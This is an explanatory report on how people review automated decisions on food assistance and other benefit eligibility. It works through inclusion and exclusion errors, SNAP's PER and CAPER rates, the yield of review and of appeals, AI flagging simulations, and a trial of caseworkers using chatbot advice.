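# Human Review of Automated Benefit and Eligibility Decisions

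## Automated eligibility decisions, their errors and where people review them

Governments and aid agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who receives food assistance, unemployment pay, home care or cash, and how much. The software compares records, calculates amounts, ranks households by estimated poverty, or flags cases that look wrong. It makes mistakes, and agencies rely on people to catch them. A reviewer is anyone who checks an automated output and can confirm it, change it or send it back. This may be a caseworker, an auditor, an appeals officer or a neighbor of the applicant.

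The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), still widely known as food stamps, is the largest food-assistance program in the United States. State agencies decide who qualifies, and the federal government has so far paid the whole cost of the benefits. A 2025 budget law requires states with high error rates to start paying a share in October 2027. Many are now buying AI systems to scan applications before benefits go out. Marketplace called these systems untested in *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

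### How the software reaches an output

The simplest systems apply fixed rules to matched databases and make no predictions. The software looks for a person's benefits record in another database. If the records agree, it continues; if they differ, it asks for proof or stops the payment. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees SNAP, describes a bot of this kind in Texas. The bot compares state and federal death records with the eligibility system. When it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case and triggers a notice of adverse action, the formal letter that precedes a cut or closure.

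An automated eligibility system makes errors when programmers translate a rule into code incorrectly or when its data are wrong. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to human oversight from two American advocacy groups, adds that automation removes the person who might have noticed the wrong entry or the unusual circumstances. One faulty rule can also harm many people, because the system applies it to every case the rule covers. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) gives the example that people who report even slightly different incomes on two aid applications can lose benefits they qualify for.

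A statistical score is a guess about something the agency has not observed, made from things it has. In countries where few people have payslips, an aid program cannot look up incomes. It can, however, survey a sample of households in detail, fit a formula that predicts poverty from housing, assets and family size, and then apply the formula to everyone. This is a proxy means test. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, set out the general logic of targeting the worst-off. Let *x* be what the agency knows about a person and *y* the degree of need. The agency estimates *f*(*x*), the probability that *y* lies above some line that marks serious need, and serves the people with the highest values of *f*(*x*) until it reaches its capacity. (A proxy means test usually predicts consumption itself and selects the lowest values, but the ranking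 and the cutoff work the same way.)

The definition of need and the size of the budget separately affect how many poor households go without benefits. If 200 of 1,000 households are poor and the program has money for 150, at least 50 poor households go without, however good the formula is. A reviewer can swap one household for another but cannot reduce the shortfall below 50.

Risk models rank case files by the chance that they contain an error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a model trained on SNAP cases that auditors had already checked. Its inputs include household size, income, shelter expenses and the time since the household's last approval. The model estimates the probability that the benefit differs from the correct amount by more than a set tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024. The score does not show where in the file any error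 is, or whether the household received too much or too little.

A fraud-risk model predicts which recipients are committing deliberate fraud. Because fraud is rare, the model can flag more honest people than fraudulent ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recipients commit fraud, and a model flags 9 of them along with 5 percent of the honest recipients. About 50 of the 59 people it flags have done nothing wrong.

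Finally, language models process the documents themselves. Chohlas-Wood envisions a model that compares pay stubs, the caseworker's entries and the benefit calculation with each other and with the state's written policy, then flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the stub. He simulated the effects of this design but did not test a working tool. Its flags would show the reviewer where to look, which a risk score does not. But the model would have only the case file, which usually contains no trace of a job the applicant never disclosed.

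Michigan already runs a tool that combines AI with rule-based indicators to check SNAP cases before approval. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports a state official's testimony that the tool had done 17,500 case reads in three months, and that about 1,500 reads had turned up more than $150,000 in "potential payment errors". According to Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, so it is unclear how many of these errors were real. Language models may also be less reliable on long files. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that they could trace themes across a case but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases.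 This result is suggestive at most for benefit files, which differ from child welfare notes.

### Two kinds of error

An inclusion error occurs when an agency approves an ineligible person or pays someone too much. An exclusion error occurs when it denies or cuts off an eligible person, or pays someone too little. Leave the amounts aside for a moment and take an invented agency with 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 are in fact eligible:

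| | Eligible (800) | Not eligible (200) |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 780 correct approvals | 80 inclusion errors |
| **Denied** | 20 exclusion errors | 120 correct denials |

The agency gets 900 cases right, so its accuracy is 90 percent. A second agency with stricter software handles the same applicants and approves 720 of the eligible people and 20 of the ineligible ones. It makes 80 exclusion errors and 20 inclusion errors, so its accuracy is also 90 percent, but it wrongly denies benefits to four times as many eligible people as the first agency.

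Checking only approvals makes the comparison more misleading. At the lenient agency, 80 of 860 approvals are wrong (9.3 percent), compared with 20 of 740 (2.7 percent) at the strict one. An official who saw only those percentages would praise the strict agency. This could happen in practice because SNAP measures payment errors in one rate (the PER) and wrongful denials in another (the CAPER).

The table does not show underpayments. For example, a household that should get $400 a month but gets $300 appears as a correct approval, even though the underpayment is an exclusion error by the definition above.

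### One application and the people who may check it

For example, a mother of two might apply for SNAP and upload pay stubs showing $600 every two weeks, but the caseworker might enter $600 a week. The system would then calculate her benefit using twice her real income, and the benefit would be too low.

A caseworker can first catch such an error during the initial decision, while the software's advice is on the screen. The caseworker sees the application, the documents and whatever the applicant said at interview, and can change any entry. In Georgia, according to the Food and Nutrition Service memo, a bot fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches with the existing record, but a state employee must review and certify the case. Other tools help with the rules and don't change the data. Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, announced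 a tool with the AI company Anthropic that answers caseworkers' questions about SNAP policy.

Preauthorization review takes place after the caseworker's determination and before any benefits go out. An experienced colleague checks the case, often only selected parts of it. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where reviewers spent under 5 minutes on each case when they checked income alone, and about 7.5 minutes when they timed a broader check. A reviewer who finds an error returns the case to the original caseworker to correct. According to the Food and Nutrition Service's advice on payment accuracy, some states also have a second person check new staff's cases before certification. The reviewer would probably find the mother's wage if instructed to check earned income, but not if instructed to check only housing costs.

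If nobody notices, a risk model or a data match may flag her case for investigation some months later. The investigator sees the flag and the file, and can ask her or her employer for more evidence. He may clear the case, correct the amount, or pursue repayment or a fraud finding. A fraud investigator is looking for people who received too much, so he may overlook an underpayment. This stage can go badly wrong, as it did at Michigan's unemployment agency. Michigan Public reports that the agency's automated system, MiDAS, sent fraud notices to tens of thousands of residents between 2013 and 2015. According to Blake, a later state review of 22,000 fraud determinations found that 93 percent involved no fraud.

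An appeal starts only if the mother suspects that the amount is wrong and files one. The appeals officer then hears the agency's reason and her objection, examines the evidence, and can reverse the decision. California's published SNAP hearing decisions follow this pattern, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses them as a source for the agency's justification, the claimant's grounds and the outcome. Many people never reach a hearing. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists the obstacles: agencies that give no notice of a decision, explain it poorly or do not tell people how to appeal, and, for those who would have to go to court, cost, time and ignorance of their rights. The errors that appeals reveal are almost all against the claimant, because a person who receives too much has little reason to complain.

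Her case might instead fall into the random sample that state auditors check each month. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 275—Performance Reporting System*. The auditor must have no prior knowledge of the household or the decision, so anyone who took part in the decision, discussed the case with the staff who did, or knows the family personally has to step aside. For a household that receives benefits, the auditor goes beyond the file by conducting a new interview and gathering new information about income and expenses. For a denial, the auditor works mainly from the case record and may contact the household if the record is not enough. Federal staff then recheck a subsample, and the state can ask for an arbitrator if it disagrees with their findings. The auditor reports errors to the agency rather than changing the decision, and the agency must act on them. After a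 wrongful denial, that can mean restoring lost benefits. Because the audit covers only sampled cases, it does not catch the same mistake in other families' files.

In some cash-transfer programs in poorer countries, local leaders or villagers at a meeting review the list of recipients after a formula has produced it. SNAP has no such stage. The reviewers typically see the names but not the scores or the data behind them. They draw on what they know about the households, such as who has died or moved away, who owns land that the survey missed, and who is destitute but absent from the list. Some programs let the community add and remove names, while others only let it send objections back to the agency.

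### Three ways in which reviewers misuse advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban quote a definition which adds that the person keeps relying on the advice despite warning signals from other sources.

Under-reliance means rejecting correct automated advice and doing worse as a result. One cause is algorithm aversion, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes as a preference for human judgment even over clearly more accurate algorithms.

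Selective adherence means following automated advice mainly when it agrees with what the reviewer already believes, for instance about a group. A reviewer shows this if she accepts a fraud flag on an immigrant's file but dismisses the same flag on a native-born person's, though her overall rate of agreement with the software may look ordinary.

Each of these criticisms assumes that someone knows the right answer. An override, in which a reviewer departs from the software's output, is wrongful only if that output was correct. Calculating the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers recognize as wrong, also requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

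### What stands in for the right answer

Agencies often have no definitive list of who is eligible. They know what applicants reported and what their databases contain, and either may be false or out of date. Some applications are denied before the agency determines eligibility. *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports that one in three SNAP applicants is denied for not getting through the process rather than for being ineligible. The agency does not know how many of them would have qualified.

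"Correct" can also mean either right given the file or right given the household's real circumstances, and the two sometimes differ. *What to Know About the SNAP PER*, from APHSA, the association of American human services agencies, points out that a case can be correct at certification and still count as an error later, because auditors may review it months afterwards with information the caseworker never had. The audit data Chohlas-Wood used describe households as the auditors found them, so he had to approximate what the caseworkers had seen.

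The intensive audit is still SNAP's best proxy for whether payments were correct, although it ignores differences below the tolerance and changes that the household had no duty to report. For denials, the auditor checks only whether the reason in the agency's notice was correct. A family that failed to send in a required document can therefore count as validly denied even if it was poor enough to qualify. If the stated reason is wrong, the denial counts as invalid, even though the household might have been ineligible on another ground.

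Proxy means tests are usually checked against a consumption survey. Interviewers ask a sample of households what they ate, bought and grew over a recent period, convert this to a monetary value and compare the total per person with a poverty line. These surveys are expensive. People also misremember, and a household can fall below the line in a bad month without being poor over the year, so some of the formula's apparent mistakes will really be noise in the survey.

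Researchers testing reviewers on case files can use an expert panel to set the correct answers. Several experienced officers decide the same case independently, and the answer is either the majority decision or a verdict they agree on. A panel can establish whether a reviewer applied the rules properly to the file, but it cannot find information missing from the file, such as an undisclosed job. The experts will also agree on the wrong answer if they share a bad habit.

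Reversals on appeal are easy to count, but they cover only the people who appealed. If 10 of the strict agency's 80 wrongly denied claimants appeal and 7 win, its records show 7 errors, and the other 73 look the same as correct decisions. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because the claimant may have brought a document to the hearing that the agency had not seen.

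## Which cases reach a reviewer

A reviewer can correct errors only in the cases she sees. Agencies have far more cases than they can review, so which ones reach a reviewer depends on a rule, a score, a flag or an applicant's complaint. Even with equally skilled reviewers, this selection can determine whether a review program removes errors or adds them.

### The yield of review

The number of errors that a review program corrects is a product of five terms:

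errors corrected = decisions × error share × share of errors reaching a reviewer × detection rate × share of detected errors corrected

The net gain is that number minus the wrongful overrides.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and gets 800 of them wrong. It picks 1,000 cases for review, and these hold 240 of the 800 errors, or 30 percent. The reviewers detect half of the 240, which is 120. The agency then corrects 80 percent of those, or 96. (The other 24 get stuck somewhere, perhaps because the caseworker never acts on the returned file.)

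10,000 × 0.08 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 96

The other 760 cases reviewed had been decided correctly. If the reviewers wrongly override 5 percent of them, they add 38 errors. The thousand reviews then produce a net reduction of 58 errors, from 800 to 742.

Even that modest gain depends on which cases the agency selects for review. A random 1,000 cases would contain about 80 errors. The same reviewers would correct 32 of them but wrongly change 46 of the 920 correct decisions, leaving the agency with 14 more errors than it started with. If they reviewed all 10,000 cases, they would correct 320 errors and introduce 460.

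The break-even point follows from the same terms. Let *p* be the chance that a reviewed case is wrong, *d* the detection rate, *c* the share of detected errors corrected and *w* the rate of wrongful overrides. Reviewing the case helps on average only if

*p* × *d* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

With the numbers above, this becomes 0.40*p* > 0.05(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed one in nine. Cutting wrongful overrides to 1 percent would lower the threshold to about one in 41, and nearly any case would then be worth reviewing. This calculation counts every error equally, whether it costs a family $60 or a year of benefits, and assumes that reviewers perform equally well on every kind of case.

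The formula has to be run separately for each kind of error. Say that 600 of the 800 errors are inclusion errors and 200 are wrongful denials, and that the agency sends only approvals to review. The share of wrongful denials that reach a reviewer is then zero, so the whole product is zero, however good the reviewers are. If each wrongful override cuts or cancels a benefit that was correct, the result looks like this:

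| | Before review | Corrected | Added by wrongful overrides | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inclusion errors** | 600 | 96 | 0 | 504 |
| **Exclusion errors** | 200 | 0 | 38 | 238 |
| **All errors** | 800 | 96 | 38 | 742 |

The total falls by 58, but 38 more eligible people now get too little or nothing. The table leaves out underpayments to keep the arithmetic simple. They occur among the approvals, and a reviewer who looks for them can fix them.

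### Risk scores and AI flags in SNAP

Chohlas-Wood's simulation of preauthorization review, published in November 2026, compares ways of choosing which cases to review. He used the federal public file of SNAP households whose benefits had been audited, covering the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. The file records the cause of each error the auditors found and the part of the case it affected. He trained a risk model on data from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and simulated reviews on data from 2024.

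Under the risk-score design, reviewers start with the highest-scoring case and work down. They cannot tell from the score where to look, so they check the same parts of every case, such as earned and unearned income. Chohlas-Wood assumed that each part takes 10 minutes to check and that a check has a 50 percent chance of finding and fixing all the errors in that part.

In the AI design, a language model flags specific possible errors, so reviewers don't have to search for them. The model is assumed to flag 80 percent of the errors visible in the file, and 80 percent of its flags are assumed to be real errors. A reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag and corrects a real error 80 percent of the time. In a combined design, reviewers first check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

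Twenty-seven jurisdictions started with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more, the level at which states must begin to share benefit costs. The combined design brought 26 of them below 6 percent, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. The combined design was cheaper in 22 of the 25 jurisdictions where both it and risk scores alone got below 6 percent. At the median, risk scores alone took about seven times as much reviewer time. These comparisons exclude the cost of building and integrating the software.

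In California, AI flags quickly brought the rate below 6 percent, while doing so with risk scores took about ten times as much staff time. But in Massachusetts, the flags ran out before the state reached the target.

Flags alone may not lower a state's error rate enough. If the model flags 80 percent of the errors visible in the file and reviewers fix 80 percent of the errors it flags, flags can remove about 64 percent of visible errors. A state with a 10 percent error rate has to remove 40 percent of its error dollars to get down to 6 percent. Flags alone can achieve that only if at least 62.5 percent of the state's error dollars come from visible errors.

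Chohlas-Wood sorted the auditors' recorded causes into those an AI could detect, such as a mistyped wage or a misapplied policy, and those that leave nothing in the file to flag, such as unreported income. He counted some ambiguous causes, such as "incomplete or incorrect information", as detectable, although some of those errors would leave no trace. Flags alone brought only 14 jurisdictions below 6 percent under a narrower definition of what the AI can detect, and all 27 under a broader one. None of his other assumptions changed that count as much.

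The sevenfold difference depends heavily on the assumed times and success rates, as Chohlas-Wood acknowledges. With flags, a reviewer needs about 8 minutes per corrected error (5 minutes divided by 0.8 × 0.8). An ordinary check takes 20 minutes per corrected error even if every part the reviewer searches contains an error, and 80 minutes if one in four does. When he raised the success rate of ordinary checks from 50 to 80 percent, the median advantage of flags fell from about sevenfold to 2.8-fold. When he instead doubled the time needed to check a flag, it fell to 4.2-fold. Even when the ranking put every case with an error first, flags kept a threefold advantage over risk-based review, because reviewers knew which cases were wrong but still had to find the mistake.

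The combined design performs best under many assumptions, but all of them set the share of flags that are real at 80 percent. If that share were 20 percent, each corrected error would take about 31 minutes, and much of the advantage over ordinary checks could disappear. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer to the truth, because the flags in the study are the auditors' own findings with some deleted at random and some false ones added.

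The model also assumes that reviewers never override a correct decision. They spend five minutes on a false flag and then dismiss it. If 80 of 100 flags were real, reviewers would correct 64 errors. If they also acted on half of the 20 false flags, they would add 10 errors, leaving a net reduction of 54. That is still a good result, but the benefit shrinks fast as the share of false flags rises. If only 20 of 100 flags were real, reviewers would correct 16 errors and add 40.

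In the combined design, reviewers check only the flagged part of a flagged case, so they can miss a large unreported wage in a file flagged for a trivial rent discrepancy. This is partly why the District of Columbia missed the target. It had to remove about 57 percent of its error dollars, and the combined design removed 55 percent. An alternative in which reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6 percent, though it usually cost more.

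The public file omits households that auditors found ineligible, so the simulated error rates start lower than the official ones nearly everywhere, and the target may be easier to reach in the simulation than in practice. The file also contains no denials, because it covers only households that received benefits, so the simulation can't test whether any of these designs would reduce wrongful denials. Chohlas-Wood warns that preauthorization review could slow approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents, especially when flags are wrong. A family that fails to answer such a request in time may lose its benefits, and that loss would not count as a payment error.

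Chohlas-Wood cites a state that used its past cases to estimate the effect of three simple rules for selecting cases, none of which used AI flags. The state projected that the rules would cut its payment error rate by about a quarter.

### When the software's own confidence picks the cases

An agency can also send a reviewer the outputs to which the software gives a low confidence score. The number of cases selected this way can depend on technical choices that have little effect on accuracy. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She compared eight reasonable ways of setting up the task. Their accuracy, measured against labels by human coders, ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 percent. But under a rule that a person should review any output scoring below 0.99, the share for review ranged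 from 0.9 to 41.0 percent across the eight setups.

In an agency with 10,000 cases, that would mean either 90 reviews or 4,100. Part of the problem was that the score did not always measure confidence in the final answer, because in some setups the program read the probability while the model was still reasoning.

An alternative is to run several setups and review the cases where they disagree. Yorke's setups, which labelled parliamentary questions by topic, disagreed on 24.3 percent of the questions. They all gave the same wrong label to another 191, judged by the human coding. Her baseline setup made about 365 errors, so a reviewer who saw only the disputed questions would have missed more than half of them. Benefit decisions are a very different task, and the shares would differ there. But the same problem could easily arise, because versions of the same model that misread a pay stub in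 the same way would agree with each other.

### What SNAP's two error rates count

The payment error rate (PER) covers households that received benefits. It has three components: payments to ineligible households, overpayments to eligible ones and underpayments. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, explains that the federal government adds these together without subtracting underpayments. In its example, a state issues $10 million in a month, including $200,000 to ineligible households. It overpays other households by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000, so its PER is 6 percent. Subtracting the underpayments would give 4 percent, which is roughly the state's net overspending rather than its total error.

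The national SNAP payment error rate (PER) for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, break this down into overpayments of 9.28 percent and underpayments of 1.33 percent. They add that most overpayments went to eligible households that got the wrong amount. In fiscal year 2023, state agencies were at fault for more than half of the overpaid dollars.

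Households that a state wrongly turned away received no payment, so they do not appear in the PER. The case and procedural error rate (CAPER) covers them by measuring the share of denials, terminations and suspensions in which the agency made at least one error. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) puts the national rate at 43.81 percent.

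The CAPER is not the share of eligible people whom states wrongly refuse. FRAC (2026), in a June article, treats it as that share when it says that in places with a CAPER above 50, more than half of eligible applicants and participants wrongly lost or failed to get benefits. This reading is wrong for two reasons.

A Case and Procedural Error Rate (CAPER) error may have nothing to do with eligibility, because the rate also covers whether the agency followed the right procedure, acted on time and sent the household a clear and accurate notice. For example, an agency that correctly denies someone whose income is too high still makes a CAPER error if it sends the letter late. The assessment has included timeliness and notice requirements since fiscal year 2012 (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2023*, 2024).

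USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the national case and procedural error rate of 44.5 percent for fiscal year 2023. The decision to deny, terminate or suspend benefits was inaccurate in 17 percent of cases, and the federal summary describes it as "insufficient" in another 2 percent. In more than half of the cases with an error, the decision was accurate but the notice, timing or procedure was at fault. As the previous section explained, someone who received an inaccurate decision may still have been ineligible for a reason the agency did not give.

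CAPER's denominator also leaves out the eligible people a state approves. An office might correctly approve 800 people and deny 200. If 34 of those denials are wrong and another 55 have a procedural fault, its CAPER is 44.5 percent, the national figure. But if all 34 people were eligible, the office wrongly denied 34 of 834 eligible applicants, or about 4 percent.

The rate can also miss people who should have received help. FRAC points out that when an applicant cannot reach a caseworker for the required interview, the case counts as a proper denial for failure to complete the interview. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) describes a lawsuit over Missouri's SNAP call centers, which were so congested that nearly half of all denials were procedural. Callers gave up on 32 percent of the calls that reached the interview queue, and some plaintiffs had called ten or twenty times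 without getting through. The judge held that denying people because they could not reach the agency was arbitrary and violated due process. Preauthorization review, as Chohlas-Wood describes it, also misses these people, because it starts from a caseworker's determination on an application and no caseworker had interviewed them.

The two rates don't have to move together. The table pairs PER figures for fiscal year 2025 from Bergh and Rosenbaum with CAPER figures for 2024 from the Food and Nutrition Service:

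| State | PER, 2025 | CAPER, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **South Dakota** | 2.47% | 7.07% |
| **Utah** | 5.54% | 67.15% |
| **Massachusetts** | 12.49% | 21.08% |
| **Georgia** | 15.21% | 82.30% |

Utah has a low payment error rate (PER) but a very high case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which covers denials. Massachusetts is over the 6 percent threshold for payment errors but has one of the lower CAPERs. Without a breakdown of the CAPER by state, we can't tell how many eligible people Utah turned away, since its high rate may come from faulty notices. Still, a state that picks cases for review to lower its PER, which determines its share of benefit costs, has no reason to pick a denial.

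### Targeted Case Review in the United Kingdom

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses its Targeted Case Review to reopen existing claims for Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a British research group, counts more than a million such reviews a year, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. Claimants have 14 days to supply evidence, which can include documents that are years old, and they risk losing the benefit if they don't.

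The group also found that only 21 percent of reviews identify a payment error, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. At a million reviews a year, that is about 210,000 reviews that find an error and 790,000 that do not. The DWP says the reviews have saved taxpayers £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments.

It is hard to say whether 21 percent is a good yield. Under the break-even rule above, reviewing cases would be well worthwhile if 21 percent of them were wrong, at least with the invented reviewers in that example. But the 21 percent is the share of reviews in which staff *found* an error, which combines two terms of the formula. It could mean that 21 percent of the selected claims were wrong and staff caught every one, or that 42 percent were wrong and they caught half. The figure also does not distinguish overpayments from underpayments. And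 without the share of errors among claims picked at random, it can't show how much targeting raises the yield.

These gaps matter more now that the DWP is testing a machine-learning model to help select claims for Targeted Case Review, a trial it disclosed in November 2026. Its permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said that human judgment remains central and that officials would look at other options if the trial went badly. The DWP will keep some of the model's criteria confidential because it says publishing them would undermine the system's integrity.

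The Administrative Fairness Lab objects that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and people from outside the UK, and that historical data could carry such a bias into a new model. For example, suppose two groups of claimants have the same error rate, 10 percent, but the department has reviewed 3,000 claims from one group and 1,000 from the other. If staff catch every error, they will have found about 300 in the first group and 100 in the second. A model that treats every unreviewed claim as correct will learn that the first group is riskier and send even more of its members to review. A model trained only on reviewed claims would avoid this problem but could still inherit other biases, for instance if staff searched one group's files more thoroughly.

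A promise that staff will make every final decision protects claimants from losing money because of the model alone, but it doesn't help someone whose correct claim the model keeps selecting for review and who has to find old bank statements each time.

As with SNAP, the review starts from people who receive a benefit, and it could find underpayments among them. WiredGov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* summarizes a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee covering all DWP benefits in 2024–25. Official errors left claimants underpaid by £1.2 billion, and claimants missed out on about £3.7 billion more because they had not reported a change in their circumstances, such as a disability getting worse. Overpayments came to £9.5 billion. The committee complained that the department's work on root causes had concentrated on claimants' errors and fraud rather than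 on officials' mistakes.

In October 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) added a narrower source of cases when it began requiring banks to flag accounts that may break benefit rules because of undeclared savings or long stays abroad. According to the DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, banks check only accounts that receive the relevant benefits. Someone whose claim was wrongly refused receives no such payment, so banks cannot flag her account. Both criteria also identify possible reasons to stop or reduce a payment, so they would not pick out a claimant who should be getting more.

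### Appeals

In an appeals system, applicants determine which denials reach a reviewer by choosing whether to appeal. The share of errors reaching a reviewer in the yield formula is then the share of wrongly denied people who appeal. An appeals officer can detect every error in the cases she sees and still correct only a small part of the total. Daw and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who studied the US disability insurance program and argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors.

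Agencies and their critics nevertheless like to quote reversal rates. Suppose that an agency denies 10,000 claims, that 1,000 of those people appeal and that 700 win. The reversal rate is 70 percent, and a newspaper might report that the agency gets most of its denials wrong. The agency might answer that it has had to reverse only 7 percent of its denials. Both could be badly off, because the same figures fit very different agencies:

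| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| **Denials** | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Wrongful denials** | 800 | 5,000 |
| **Wrongly denied people who appeal and win** | 700 | 700 |
| **Correctly denied people who appeal and lose** | 300 | 300 |
| **Reversal rate** | 70% | 70% |
| **Wrongful denials that nobody appeals** | 100 | 4,300 |

Eight percent of agency A's denials are wrong, compared with 50 percent of agency B's. Nearly all of the people wrongly denied by agency A appeal, but only 14 percent of those wrongly denied by agency B do.

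In symbols, let *e* be the share of denials that are wrong, *a* the chance that a wrongly denied person appeals and *b* the chance that a correctly denied person does. If appeals officers always reach the right answer, then

appeal rate = *ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*

reversal rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

An agency's records give the two rates on the left, but the right side has three unknowns. Multiplying the rates gives *ea*, which here is 10 percent × 70 percent = 7 percent, so at least 7 percent of all denials were wrong. If all 9,000 people who did not appeal were also eligible, the error share would be 97 percent. Only checking denials that nobody appealed, for instance through a random audit, can narrow that range.

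Wrongly and correctly denied people probably appeal at different rates in most cases, so *a* does not equal *b* and the reversal rate does not match the error rate. People who know they earn too much have little reason to appeal, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate. But some of the people with the best claims may be the least able to appeal, because they are ill, don't read the language well or never understood why they were denied.

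The quality of an agency's notices probably has a large effect on which cases reach a reviewer. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, note that in California's version of SNAP the notice of action is often the only justification applicants can see. If the notice gives the wrong reason, applicants may gather evidence on the wrong point or conclude that they have no case. Faulty notices appear to be common nationally. In the Food and Nutrition Service's breakdown for 2023, 18 percent of the notices for denials, terminations and suspensions were inaccurate, 15 percent were not specific, clear or understandable, and in 7 percent of cases the agency sent no notice. These faults raise a state's case and procedural error rate (CAPER), and they can also keep wrongful denials from reaching an appeals officer.

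A reversal rate can also change while the agency's decisions stay the same. Suppose agency B makes its appeal form longer, and 200 of the 300 people with losing cases give up, while everyone with a winning case still appeals. The reversal rate rises from 70 to 87.5 percent. If instead a legal-aid group persuades another 1,000 denied applicants to appeal and half of them win, the rate falls to 60 percent, even though 500 more people get the benefits they were due.

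## Experiments on how reviewers respond to wrong automated advice

The yield formula requires knowing how often reviewers catch a wrong output and how often they override a correct one, but agencies rarely have these numbers. Researchers can measure both by preparing cases with known answers and attaching wrong advice to some of them. Two trials published in 2026 tested AI tools with people who work on US benefit claims. The other experiments below involve school administration, hiring, lending and a prediction task, so they provide some evidence about how people treat advice but less about benefit offices.

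### SNAP caseworkers and a chatbot with a fixed error rate

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide eligibility. They averaged about four years of experience, but they cover many programs and have less SNAP training than government eligibility workers.

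Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that SNAP auditors had attributed to agencies, and at least two former or current auditors confirmed each answer. One question asks whether a client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. Among adults, only those who are over 60 or disabled can. Wrong advice could lead an older client to omit the deduction and get too little, or a younger client who isn't disabled to claim it and get too much.

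A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had collected answers in advance from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, then chosen the most helpful correct answer to each question and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong answer. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53 percent (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100 percent. They asked the caseworkers not to look anything up.

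The control group got 49 percent of the questions right, compared with the 20 to 25 percent that guessing would produce. The other groups did better, and a more accurate chatbot helped more:

| Chatbot | Its average accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gain over no chatbot | Shortfall against the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 49% | – | – |
| **Low quality (53–73%)** | 63% | 57% | 8 points | 6 points |
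| **Medium quality (80–93%)** | 87% | 73% | 24 points | 14 points |
| **High quality (96–100%)** | 98% | 76% | 27 points | 22 points |

(The averages in the second column weight each version of the chatbot by the number of caseworkers who saw it.)

The chatbot's accuracy was 11 points higher in the high group than in the medium group, but the caseworkers' accuracy was only 3 points higher. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers kept rejecting correct suggestions, especially on questions they found hard. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered 65 percent of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22 percent without it. They would have answered 100 percent correctly if they had followed every suggestion.

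To measure the harm from wrong advice, the researchers looked at the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers. They graded difficulty by how well the control group had done. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy (4)** | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| **Medium (11)** | 54% | 79% | 22% |
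| **Hard (20)** | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| **All 35** | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong advice reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own. Accuracy on these questions fell from 75 to 30 percent among all participants, a relative fall of 60 percent, and by about 70 percent among those who passed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues describe the fall as about two-thirds. Its exact size is uncertain because there were only four easy questions, but it is large on either figure.

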